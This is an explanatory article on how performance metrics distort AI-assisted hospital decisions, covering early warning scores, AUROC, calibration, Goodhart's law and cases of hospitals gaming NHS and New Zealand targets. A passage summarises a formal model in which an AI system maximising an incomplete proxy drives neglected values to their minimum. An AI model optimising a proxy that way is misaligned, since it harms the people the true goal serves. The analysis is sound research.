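# Why performance metrics can distort AI-assisted decisions, and how to choose and validate better ones

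## What are performance metrics, and where do they enter an AI-assisted decision?

A performance metric is a number that people use to judge a model, a person or an organisation. Examples include accuracy, waiting time, cost per case and the number of alerts a system sends in a day. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to support decisions rely heavily on these numbers, because an observer learns almost nothing from watching a predictive model handle one case. But each number stands in for something harder to measure, and a model or a hospital can do well on the number while doing badly at what it stands for. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from medicine.

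*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, and links delays in stepping up their care to higher mortality and longer stays. Many hospitals therefore use an early warning score to notice when patients on ordinary wards are becoming dangerously ill. The score combines pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and other readings into a single number. When the number passes a set level, a nurse or a rapid response team gets an alert and goes to look at the patient. Some scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), are simple sums that a nurse can do on paper. Others come from machine learning, such as eCARTv5, which was trained on about 900,000 past admissions.

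### Goal, proxy, label, metric and target

The hospital's goal is for fewer patients to die or come to harm from a decline that staff could have caught. The hospital's records don't contain this number, because whether staff could have caught a decline is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in place of the goal. For eCARTv5, the proxy is a transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU), or a death on the ward, within 24 hours of a score.

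The label is the outcome the model is trained to predict, as it appears in each patient's record. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) built their label from transfer and discharge entries in the electronic record, and used the time of the last recorded vital sign as the time of death. Every label is a proxy in this sense, but many proxies, such as a ward's response time, are never used as labels.

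A metric is a number someone uses to judge the result, such as how often the model's alerts are right or how quickly staff answer them. It becomes a target when someone tells, pays or presses people to reach a particular value.

Suppose a patient's pneumonia worsens overnight. The score rises, an alert brings a nurse, and early treatment on the ward keeps her out of intensive care. This is a success by the hospital's goal, but the label records no event, so the alert counts as a false alarm.

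### A worked example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 ward patients, of whom 20 have the condition. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%, so it wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. The table compares this model with one that never sends an alert.

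| | Ward model | Never alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition, flagged | 16 | 0 |
| Patients with the condition, missed | 4 | 20 |
| False alerts | 98 | 0 |
| Patients without the condition, left alone | 882 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 14.0% | none (no alerts) |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 16 plus 882 out of 1,000. The model that flags no one scores about eight percentage points higher. Accuracy counts a missed patient the same as an unnecessary visit, so it hides which kind of error the model makes. It also depends mostly on the 980 patients without the condition, because they far outnumber the 20 who have it.

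Real conditions can be even rarer. In *Ensemble Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Meningitis in ICU* (2025), 0.46% of the patients studied had meningitis, so a classifier that always predicted "no meningitis" would be more than 99% accurate and miss every case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) state more generally in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the more unequal the two groups are in size, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by putting everyone in the larger one.

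Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have, or will have, the condition. At 14%, staff make 114 visits to find 16 patients, or about seven visits for each one. Positive predictive value doesn't measure how many patients the model missed. A model that flagged one patient, correctly, would have a positive predictive value of 100% but miss the other 19. The value also depends on how common the condition is. If 40 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 32 true alerts and 96 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 25% with no change in the model.

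Sensitivity, by contrast, doesn't account for false alerts, so a model that flags everybody scores 100%. Specificity doesn't account for missed cases, and a model can score 100% by never alerting. A specificity of 90% also sounds better than 98 wasted visits, though both describe the same result here.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions at all. Both are calculated from patients whose true condition is already known, whereas a doctor has the test result and wants to know the condition. The paper suggests that researchers report these metrics partly because they are easier to measure. Van Calster and colleagues make the same distinction in milder terms, calling predictive values "more clinically relevant". The argument seems right for a doctor assessing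 one flagged patient. It is weaker for a hospital deciding whether to install the system, because the hospital needs to know that the system will miss 4 in 20 patients who have the condition.

All these figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold for an alert, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Statisticians call this ability to rank patients "discrimination".

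The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks predicted risks, so it does not measure whether those risks are correct or how many alerts staff will face. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, even though the model would then steer even a woman who almost certainly has cancer away from the more extensive operation.

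Researchers disagree about using the AUROC for rare conditions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) prefers the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity and so reflects the burden of false alerts. Van Calster and colleagues object that it leaves out the people the model correctly did not flag (882 in the example) and changes with the prevalence of the condition, so it no longer measures ranking alone. Their argument about what the AUROC means is more convincing, but they also accept that no AUROC value marks the point where a model becomes useful.

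Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them should go on to have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian tumour model had an AUROC of 0.91 in the validation data that Van Calster and colleagues used, yet 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. A well-calibrated model can also fail to distinguish between patients. If a model gave each of the 1,000 patients above a 2% risk, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 20 of them have the condition, but its predictions wouldn't help ward staff decide whom to visit.

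### Four places where a number steers the decision

Numbers enter the hospital's decision through the label, the statistic used to win approval or a sale, the alert threshold, and the figure used to judge staff. Different people usually control these. The developer chooses the label before the hospital sees the product, and the payer who sets a staff target may never have seen the model.

The label defines what counts as deterioration for the model. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* criticises an earlier paediatric model for using any transfer to the intensive care unit as its label, because such transfers reflect clinicians' judgement, staffing and how full the unit is, as well as the child's condition. If the unit has no free bed, a very sick child may stay on the ward and be recorded as not having deteriorated. Churpek and colleagues concede a related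 problem with eCARTv5, since they could not separate unexpected transfers from planned ones.

The choice of label can also bias a comparison between products. One earlier evaluation counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues point out that this may have favoured the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the records company Epic, if clinicians could see that score when they decided whether to call.

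The AUROC is the dominant statistic for approval and purchase in this field. Churpek and colleagues tuned eCARTv5 to maximise it and used it to compare the model with its rivals. The results were the basis for the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Buyers can see the same statistic in the product's entry in the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) registry, which gives 0.834 from one study and 0.895 from another. The two studies used different patients and sampled the scores differently, so the higher figure is not evidence of a better version. Both studies also list an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance, which is a reason to want independent checks.

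The comparison by Edelson and colleagues, which covered 362,926 admissions, shows that AUROC can miss differences that matter to a hospital choosing between scores. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829, and the Rothman Index, a commercial AI score, had 0.828. Yet at high-risk thresholds matched on specificity, NEWS flagged 67% of the patients who deteriorated and the Rothman Index flagged 47%. The median warning was eight hours for NEWS and zero for the Rothman Index, counting a missed event as zero hours. NEWS also alerted on far more patients, 51,491 against 29,036, so a hospital short of nurses might still choose the Rothman Index.

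Then someone has to set the threshold, the level at which a score triggers action. The same study reports results for NEWS at its two usual thresholds, 5 and 7. At 5, NEWS produced alerts for 32% of admissions and caught 84% of those with a deterioration. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced these figures to 14% and 67%, which meant 63,810 fewer patients with an alert and 2,817 more deteriorations without one. The score, the patients and the AUROC are the same at both thresholds.

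Hospitals and developers have several methods for choosing the threshold. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, which tested a model at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, compared statistical rules with an approach based on the number of alarms per 100 patient-days. One of the statistical rules, Youden's index, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never true in medicine. Any threshold implies a judgment about how many false alerts are acceptable for each deteriorating patient detected.

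The last number measures how staff respond. NHS England's *Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN) scheme for 2023/24* (2022) tied part of hospitals' income to their handling of deteriorating patients. The indicator covered all unplanned adult admissions to critical care, with a few exclusions, and counted those with a timely, fully recorded response. Staff had to record the patient's score on NEWS2 (the updated NEWS), the times of deterioration, escalation and response, and a management plan. A score of 5 or 6 required a response within 60 minutes, and a score of 7 or more required one within 30.

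Payment rose evenly from zero at 10% compliance to its maximum at 30%, so a hospital at 20% earned half the maximum. The money went to the hospital, although the compliance rate depended on what ward staff did and recorded. NEWS2 involves no AI, but an AI score that altered the timing of calls to staff could affect the same rate.

Here too, the proxy differs from the goal in some cases. The calculation leaves out patients who die on the ward without reaching critical care, as well as those whom staff treat so promptly that they do not need it. A fast response also counts as a failure if nobody records it.

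### Why organisations measure at all

Even so, a hospital that ignored the numbers and trusted experienced staff instead would lose a good deal. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the most surprising result was that NEWS, which is public and needs no computer, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic's record systems covered 48% of US acute hospital beds in 2022, but the company had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed and validated the index. Two earlier studies, which used different definitions of deterioration, had pointed the other way. Without shared metrics, hospitals could not even identify that disagreement and would be choosing tools by reputation.

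Metrics also let outsiders hold an organisation to account. NHS England required every hospital in the scheme to report its performance nationally so that hospitals and their funders could compare results and regional teams could direct support where it was needed. A hospital's assurance that its staff respond quickly would not be enough for either purpose.

Counting can also correct a biased impression. A tally of response times by patient group can show a ward manager that some patients get less attention than others, even if she sincerely believes they all get the same. Models need the same check. Churpek and colleagues calculated the AUROC of eCARTv5 separately by race and found that it ranged from 0.814 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 0.862 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, a gap that nobody could see from the bedside.

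Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, says metrics have brought real improvements in medicine, business and education, but warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people target it (Goodhart's law). He also cautions that if managers can choose when to apply a metric, it can mask decisions they made on other grounds. For example, a hospital that cites response times only against nurses it already wants to discipline is not using the metric to correct its bias.

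## Why does a measure become less reliable once it is optimised?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banking. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. The new doctrine was to target the money supply, because in past data it had tracked things governments wanted to control, such as spending, fairly steadily. Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. He later called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

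A measure can become less reliable even when it reflects a real relationship. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. When the authorities start to act on such a relationship, banks and traders change what they do, and the old data no longer describe their behaviour.

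Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, made a different claim at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference in May 1974 but did not publish it until December 1976, so Goodhart published first, although Manheim thinks Campbell probably had the idea before him.

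One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could make it inaccurate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. The pressure could also corrupt the justice process, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

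The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on audit in British universities. Goodhart's own claim was about predicting from past data and didn't involve cheating. Campbell's was a matter of degree, and he was as worried about the damage to policing or teaching as about the damage to the statistics. Strathern's version is all or nothing, which is too strong if taken literally. A metric can become a worse guide to the goal while outcomes improve. A hospital can tolerate a less reliable metric if its patients are doing better, but the problem is much more serious if they are doing worse. The term "proxy failure" covers both cases.

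### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but do different amounts of harm.

The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect measurement. Suppose a health service ranks its clinics by last year's score and picks the best. Each score is the clinic's true quality plus an error, such as luck in which patients came. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score, as their sum, then has a standard deviation of about 1.414. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of clinics have an average score of about 3.77. Because quality and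 error vary equally across clinics, only half of that average, about 1.88, is quality.

| Clinics chosen by score | Average score | Average quality | Average quality if the service could choose on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The gain in quality is half as large as it appears, but it is still a gain, because the average clinic has a quality of 0. Stricter selection widens the gap between score and quality, yet quality keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", which is true of the gap but doesn't mean that selection does harm. If the errors are fresh next year, the winning clinics' average score will fall to about 1.88, and a manager who took the first score at face value will wrongly conclude that their quality has declined. A developer who tries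 hundreds of versions of a model on one set of patients and keeps the best scorer can be misled in the same way.

This fairly reassuring result assumes a bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the highest scores are due almost entirely to error, and stricter selection eventually produces no gain in quality.

The extremal mechanism applies when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Suppose a hospital's wards respond to alerts in 20 to 60 minutes, and the faster wards have fewer deaths. The hospital then demands a response within three minutes. Nurses interrupt other patients' care to respond in time, and deaths rise.

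Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The analysts may have fitted a straight line to a curve, which did no harm between 20 and 60 minutes because the curve is nearly straight there. Or a different process may take over at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The hospital can't tell from its existing data which of these it faces, if either, because no ward has ever worked that fast.

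In the causal mechanism, the organisation's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the outcome. Suppose wards with more nurses both answer alerts faster and lose fewer patients. Response time then predicts deaths, although staffing drives both. If the hospital hires nurses for every short-staffed ward, deaths fall, but response time becomes a worse metric. It now differs between wards mostly for incidental reasons, such as corridor length, and no longer shows where patients are safest. If the hospital instead has a clerk press "attended" as soon as each alert arrives, recorded response times fall but deaths don't.

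An intervention can also break one of the causal links between the goal and the metric. For example, a patient's condition determines what a nurse writes in the chart, and the chart determines the ward's score. If new software fills in normal readings by default, the score stays good whatever happens to the patient.

This can happen without bad faith and, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, even when nobody has misunderstood the original relationship. But misunderstanding makes it more likely. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. The students ask pointless questions, which take up lesson time, and everybody learns less.

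The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own aims. If an office pays its help desk per closed ticket, staff may split one request into three tickets and close hard ones without solving them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A better-attested case comes from public health. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes how French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, began paying for dead rats in 1902. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, and tailless rats began to appear in the streets. Some people bred rats for the money and released them when the scheme ended, and the rat population surged.

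People can exploit a metric even when nobody pays them to raise it. Suppose hospitals buy whichever early warning score has the highest published AUROC. That AUROC depends both on the product and on how easy the test patients were to classify. A vendor who knows this can test its most profitable products on easy patients and its least profitable ones on hard patients. Hospitals will then tend to buy the products that are most profitable for the vendor.

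The people a model scores can also adapt. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the law to models that allocate resources such as consumer credit. Statisticians usually penalise a model's complexity to stop it from fitting noise. The paper finds that if they ignore the costs of manipulation, the penalty they choose is not the best one for society, and that averaging several models reduces those costs.

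### Honest effort in the wrong place

A metric can also do harm when it is perfectly accurate and nobody cheats. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in a 1991 paper on workers with more than one task. If an employer can measure only one of two tasks, a bonus for that task leads the worker to put more effort into it and less into the other, because the worker's time and energy are limited.

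A simple hypothetical case shows how strong the effect can be. A nurse is content to work eight hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between two tasks. The hospital can count the alerts she answers but can't observe how closely she watches the patients who have not set off an alert. In this example, the value of her shift is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, so a shift that leaves out either task is worth nothing. On a salary, she spends four hours on each, as the hospital asks, and the value is 16.

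Now the hospital adds a small bonus for each hour's worth of answered alerts. She loses nothing by moving an hour from watching to answering, and she earns the bonus, so she stops watching and only answers alerts. She may also work a longer day. The number of answered alerts more than doubles and the records are accurate, but the value of her shift falls to zero.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that in a case like this it is best to pay no bonus. This explains why many employers pay a flat salary even when some of the work is easy to count. They gave the example of teachers. Paying teachers for test scores could improve the scores at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

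The result assumes that the worker is willing to do a reasonable job without the bonus and that the tasks compete for her time. If answering alerts taught the nurse which of her other patients to watch, a bonus for answering them might also improve her care of those patients. A real nurse cares about her patients and is unlikely to abandon them completely for a small payment, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

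### A proxy pursued to its limit

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell generalise the same competition for resources in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They model an AI system whose designers can't write down everything they care about, but the mathematics applies equally to an organisation with a target. Neth (2026) restates and criticises their results in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

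In this model, a list of numbers called features describes the state of the world. Each feature has a lowest possible value. More of any feature increases true value but uses more resources, and a limit on resources rules out having a lot of everything. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The optimiser, whether a person or a machine, moves between states within the limit until it can't raise the proxy any further.

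They prove that by then every feature the proxy leaves out has fallen to its minimum. If one had not, the optimiser could lower it a little without affecting the proxy, and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its highest.

Neth's example has two features, x and y. Neth suggests happiness and beauty, but for a hospital x could be the speed of response to alerts and y the care given to patients without alerts. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The possible states are those where x and y are at least zero and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, which makes it about 6.64.

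Suppose the hospital starts at x = 3 and y = 3. It has spare resources, since 2^3 + 2^3 is only 16. The table shows one route it could take if it uses up the spare resources first and then cuts y to free resources for more x.

| Step | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
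| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value rises at first, so early results would look like proof that the target works, but it then falls well below where it started. Each cut in y also adds less x than the one before, and the last cut removes a whole unit of y to add 0.08 of x.

A hospital that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends in the same place, but maximising x raises its true value slightly, from 4 to 4.25. It would have done better to stop at x = 4 and y = 2, where its true value would have been 6.

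Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition, which they call compactness, under which pursuing a proxy does harm. It concerns the set of states that are possible with the available resources and at least as good as some chosen level, ignoring the features' minimum values. Roughly, this set must include its edges and be bounded in every direction, whatever level is chosen. They prove that if and only if compactness holds, pursuing any proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough.

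Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem shows that a proxy would be disastrous if neglected things could get bad enough, but not whether they can. Compactness holds in the example above, yet the hospital that started at 2 and 2 came to no harm, because y could not go below zero. If y could have fallen to −10, maximising x would have left a true value of about −5.7.

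The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value that has a floor. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. The hospital that starts at 3 and 3 still ends up worse off, but compactness now fails. Since compactness depends on the choice of scale, it doesn't explain why the hospital ends up worse off.

Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that at least one neglected feature be above its minimum in the best feasible states. If so, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some neglected feature be above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than today's. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance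 holds for both hospitals, but Actual Balance holds only for the one that starts at 3 and 3. The best feasible state with y at zero is worth 4.25, which is less than that hospital's starting value of 6 but more than the other's 4.

Neth's objections to compactness seem decisive. Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it requires that losing the neglected feature would make things worse. But it turns an abstract theorem into a question managers can discuss, which is whether any response time could make up for the care of patients without alerts falling to its legal minimum. If none could, then at some point the response target starts to do harm.

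The theorems describe where optimisation ends but, as Neth acknowledges, not how fast an organisation gets there. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who react strategically. Few hospitals pursue any target so single-mindedly that everything else falls to its minimum.

### Pressure, and what contains it

John and colleagues make a broader but looser claim, which fits that last point better. They argue that the rat bounty, teaching to the test, drug addiction and the peacock's tail are all cases of the same process, in which rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, although divergence doesn't always follow.

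A measure becomes less reliable under optimisation only if it has consequences for those it measures and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. The researchers think the second condition is more likely to hold in a complicated system, because nobody can trace the effects of every possible action. Actions that raise only the measure also tend to take less effort than actions that serve the goal as well, so a search for the easiest way to score well will usually find them. The search doesn't have to be deliberate. If a health service closes its lowest-scoring clinics each year, the remaining clinics will increasingly be those whose habits produce high scores, even if no one at any clinic has thought about the metric.

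Several things can limit how much optimisation degrades a measure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that they are almost impossible to fake. Others inflate without losing information, as when every school raises its grades by the same amount and the ranking of students stays the same. Whoever sets the proxy may also be under pressure to correct it. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing loses money and may go out of business, while a public body with a secure budget can keep using a failing metric for years. Hospitals in a public system are closer to the public body, which is one reason their targets are a useful test case.

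Critics can object that the theory covers too much. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that people who take drugs are acting on their own preferences. If so, the brain's reward signals have no separate goal to diverge from, and addiction is not proxy failure. John and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and reply that this view rules out proxy failure by assumption. The dispute matters for other proxies too, because nobody can show that a proxy has failed without some independent idea of the goal. The goal is less disputed in hospitals than in most settings, since almost everyone agrees that fewer avoidable deaths would be better.

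Neth gives a counterexample to the claim that neglecting a feature must reduce true value. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x and y are non-negative and sum to at most 5. Maximising the proxy sets y to 5 and the neglected feature, x, to 0, which also maximises true value.

A third difficulty is that the theory is hard to test, because other forces may cancel the pressure it describes. If a metric keeps working under a heavy incentive, a defender of the theory can always say that something contained the pressure. John and colleagues admit that their link between complexity and failure still needs a rigorous test. Their account is more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for predicting that they will happen.

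### When a proxy can safely be pursued

A proxy is safest when the easiest way to improve the number also serves the goal. A ward can lower its count of laboratory-confirmed infections by preventing infections or, with less work, by sending fewer samples to the laboratory. The count is therefore a reasonable target only if somebody else decides when to test. Using a metric to choose among clinics as they already are is also safer than paying them to raise it, because selection alone gives them no reason to change what they do. Modest targets that some wards already meet avoid the problem of the three-minute response.

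Protecting what the metric leaves out can matter more than improving the metric. In Neth's example, suppose the hospital that starts at 3 and 3 guarantees that y will never fall below 2. Maximising x then takes it to x = 4 and y = 2, where true value is 6, no worse than at the start. A minimum number of nurses for patients without alerts would work the same way. The hospital only needs to measure that care well enough to notice when it drops below the minimum.

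Measuring the goal itself is sometimes worth the cost. Neth compares that cost with the true value lost by maximising the proxy instead. In the example the loss is about 2.4, the difference between 6.64 and 4.25, so the hospital should pay for better measurement if it costs less than that. The hospital that starts at 2 and 2 would lose just as much by this standard, even though its target leaves it better off than before, so an improvement on last year doesn't show that the proxy was the right one.

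If the goal is impractical to measure, the remaining option is to optimise the proxy for a while and stop when outcomes get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly switching to a new proxy built from the features that matter most and least at that moment. In theory, this reaches the best outcome, but it requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, which would leave little need for a proxy.

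Stopping in time requires much less, since the hospital only has to know whether its patients are doing better or worse overall. Even that can be hard to tell, because deaths may rise due to a bad winter rather than the target, and some of the harm from neglected care appears months later. A hospital that raises its response target every month but reviews its deaths once a year could pass the best point and not find out for most of a year.

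## What happened when hospitals were judged by a few numbers?

Hospitals have worked under numerical targets for decades, so their records can be used to check the theory against what happened to patients. None of the targets described here involved AI. They did harm in three main ways: staff altered records, hospitals neglected care that the target left out, and doctors avoided patients who might worsen the figures. Yet some targets seem to have saved many lives, even where hospitals gamed them.

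### England's "targets and terror"

In 2001 the government began giving National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England an annual star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. It published the ratings, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production targets.

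The reported figures improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency (A&E) department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using A&E. Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the same target became a key one for their star ratings, so missing it now had consequences. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

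In March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned operations had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because something that shortened waits across the whole UK would have shown up in all four countries. But much of the data came from the organisations being judged, and Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

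### How investigators found altered records

Researchers can check a hospital's figures against a record that the hospital doesn't control. In 2004–05 English hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Falsification may not explain the whole gap, because patients can misjudge a wait or start counting at a different moment. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that patients really were moving through A&E faster.

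Investigators also looked for response times that bunched just inside the eight-minute limit. If nobody alters ambulance records, a graph of response times should decline unevenly after its peak, with no spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show an example with such a spike, which strongly implies that somebody had reclassified slightly late arrivals as on time. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance services.

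A&E waits also clustered at four hours, though less sharply. This pattern is harder to interpret because A&E staff can decide to move a patient after three hours and 55 minutes, whereas an ambulance crew can't control the traffic well enough to arrive just inside eight minutes repeatedly.

In 2002, the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 NHS organisations. It found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only 3. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that nine organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these cases involved junior staff who followed an incorrect procedure, while others looked deliberate. Nobody audited the data systematically, so these figures can't show how common gaming was across the NHS.

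Hospitals could also meet a target without falsifying records. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until A&E staff were sure they could see them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

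### New Zealand's six-hour target

New Zealand introduced a similar target in 2009, with weaker incentives. Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. The health ministry published results every three months, and the minister put informal pressure on the chief executives of health boards that missed the target.

*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals that together handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits. It used records from 2007 to 2012, 68 staff interviews and three tests for gaming.

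The first test examines the last digits of recorded stays. Among stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should be exactly 360, the only value in that range that meets the target. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020) reports that the actual share ranged from 11% to 38% across the hospitals. At three hospitals, the excess appeared only after the national target began, and the fourth had adopted its own six-hour target a year earlier. This timing makes a habit of rounding a less likely explanation for the extra zeros.

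The second test measures the spike before the limit by taking the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before six hours and subtracting the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9% left in those last 15 minutes, and 4% and 2% left in the neighbouring periods, the spike is 9 minus 3, or 6 percentage points. Like the English A&E spike, it can reflect real effort as well as false entries.

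The third test counts stays of 15 minutes or less. At Hospital 4, 24% of patients in 2012 had stays this short, largely because staff sent people referred by their family doctors straight to a short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency visits. Tenbensel and colleagues accept that this can be good care, but they classify it as gaming because the added quick visits make the 95% target easier to reach.

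| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Excess of stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes, 2011–12 | Spike before the limit, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Very high | Over 8 points |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate | About 4 points |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Moderate | About 4 points |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Very high | About 4 points |

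The extra visits explain little of Hospital 4's result. If 24% of its patients in the last quarter of 2012 had these very short stays, about 97.1% of the rest met the target, still above 95%. The short-stay unit probably mattered more, since staff could also move patients there who were nearing six hours and had no ward bed.

The interviewer didn't ask about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals described recording patients as gone while they were still in the emergency department. One at Hospital 2 called this "quite unsafe". Another described a "black hole" between when a patient disappeared from the department's screen and when she reached the ward.

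Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the target the most, in very different circumstances. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff, who had few extra beds and resorted to moving patients into ward corridors and recording false departure times. Hospital 4 spent five times as much per visit on meeting the target and opened a larger department in 2011, and its senior managers made the short-stay unit part of a plan for the whole hospital. At Hospital 3, the pressure was weaker and some clinicians objected to falsifying times. It was also the only one of the four to fall far short of the target, so it looked the worst in the published figures.

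Gaming grew at all four hospitals between 2009 and 2012, but most of the real improvement came in the first 18 months. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, point out that earlier studies had mostly found gaming where large payments or jobs were at stake, whereas in New Zealand publicity and informal pressure were enough to cause it.

### Did shorter waits save lives?

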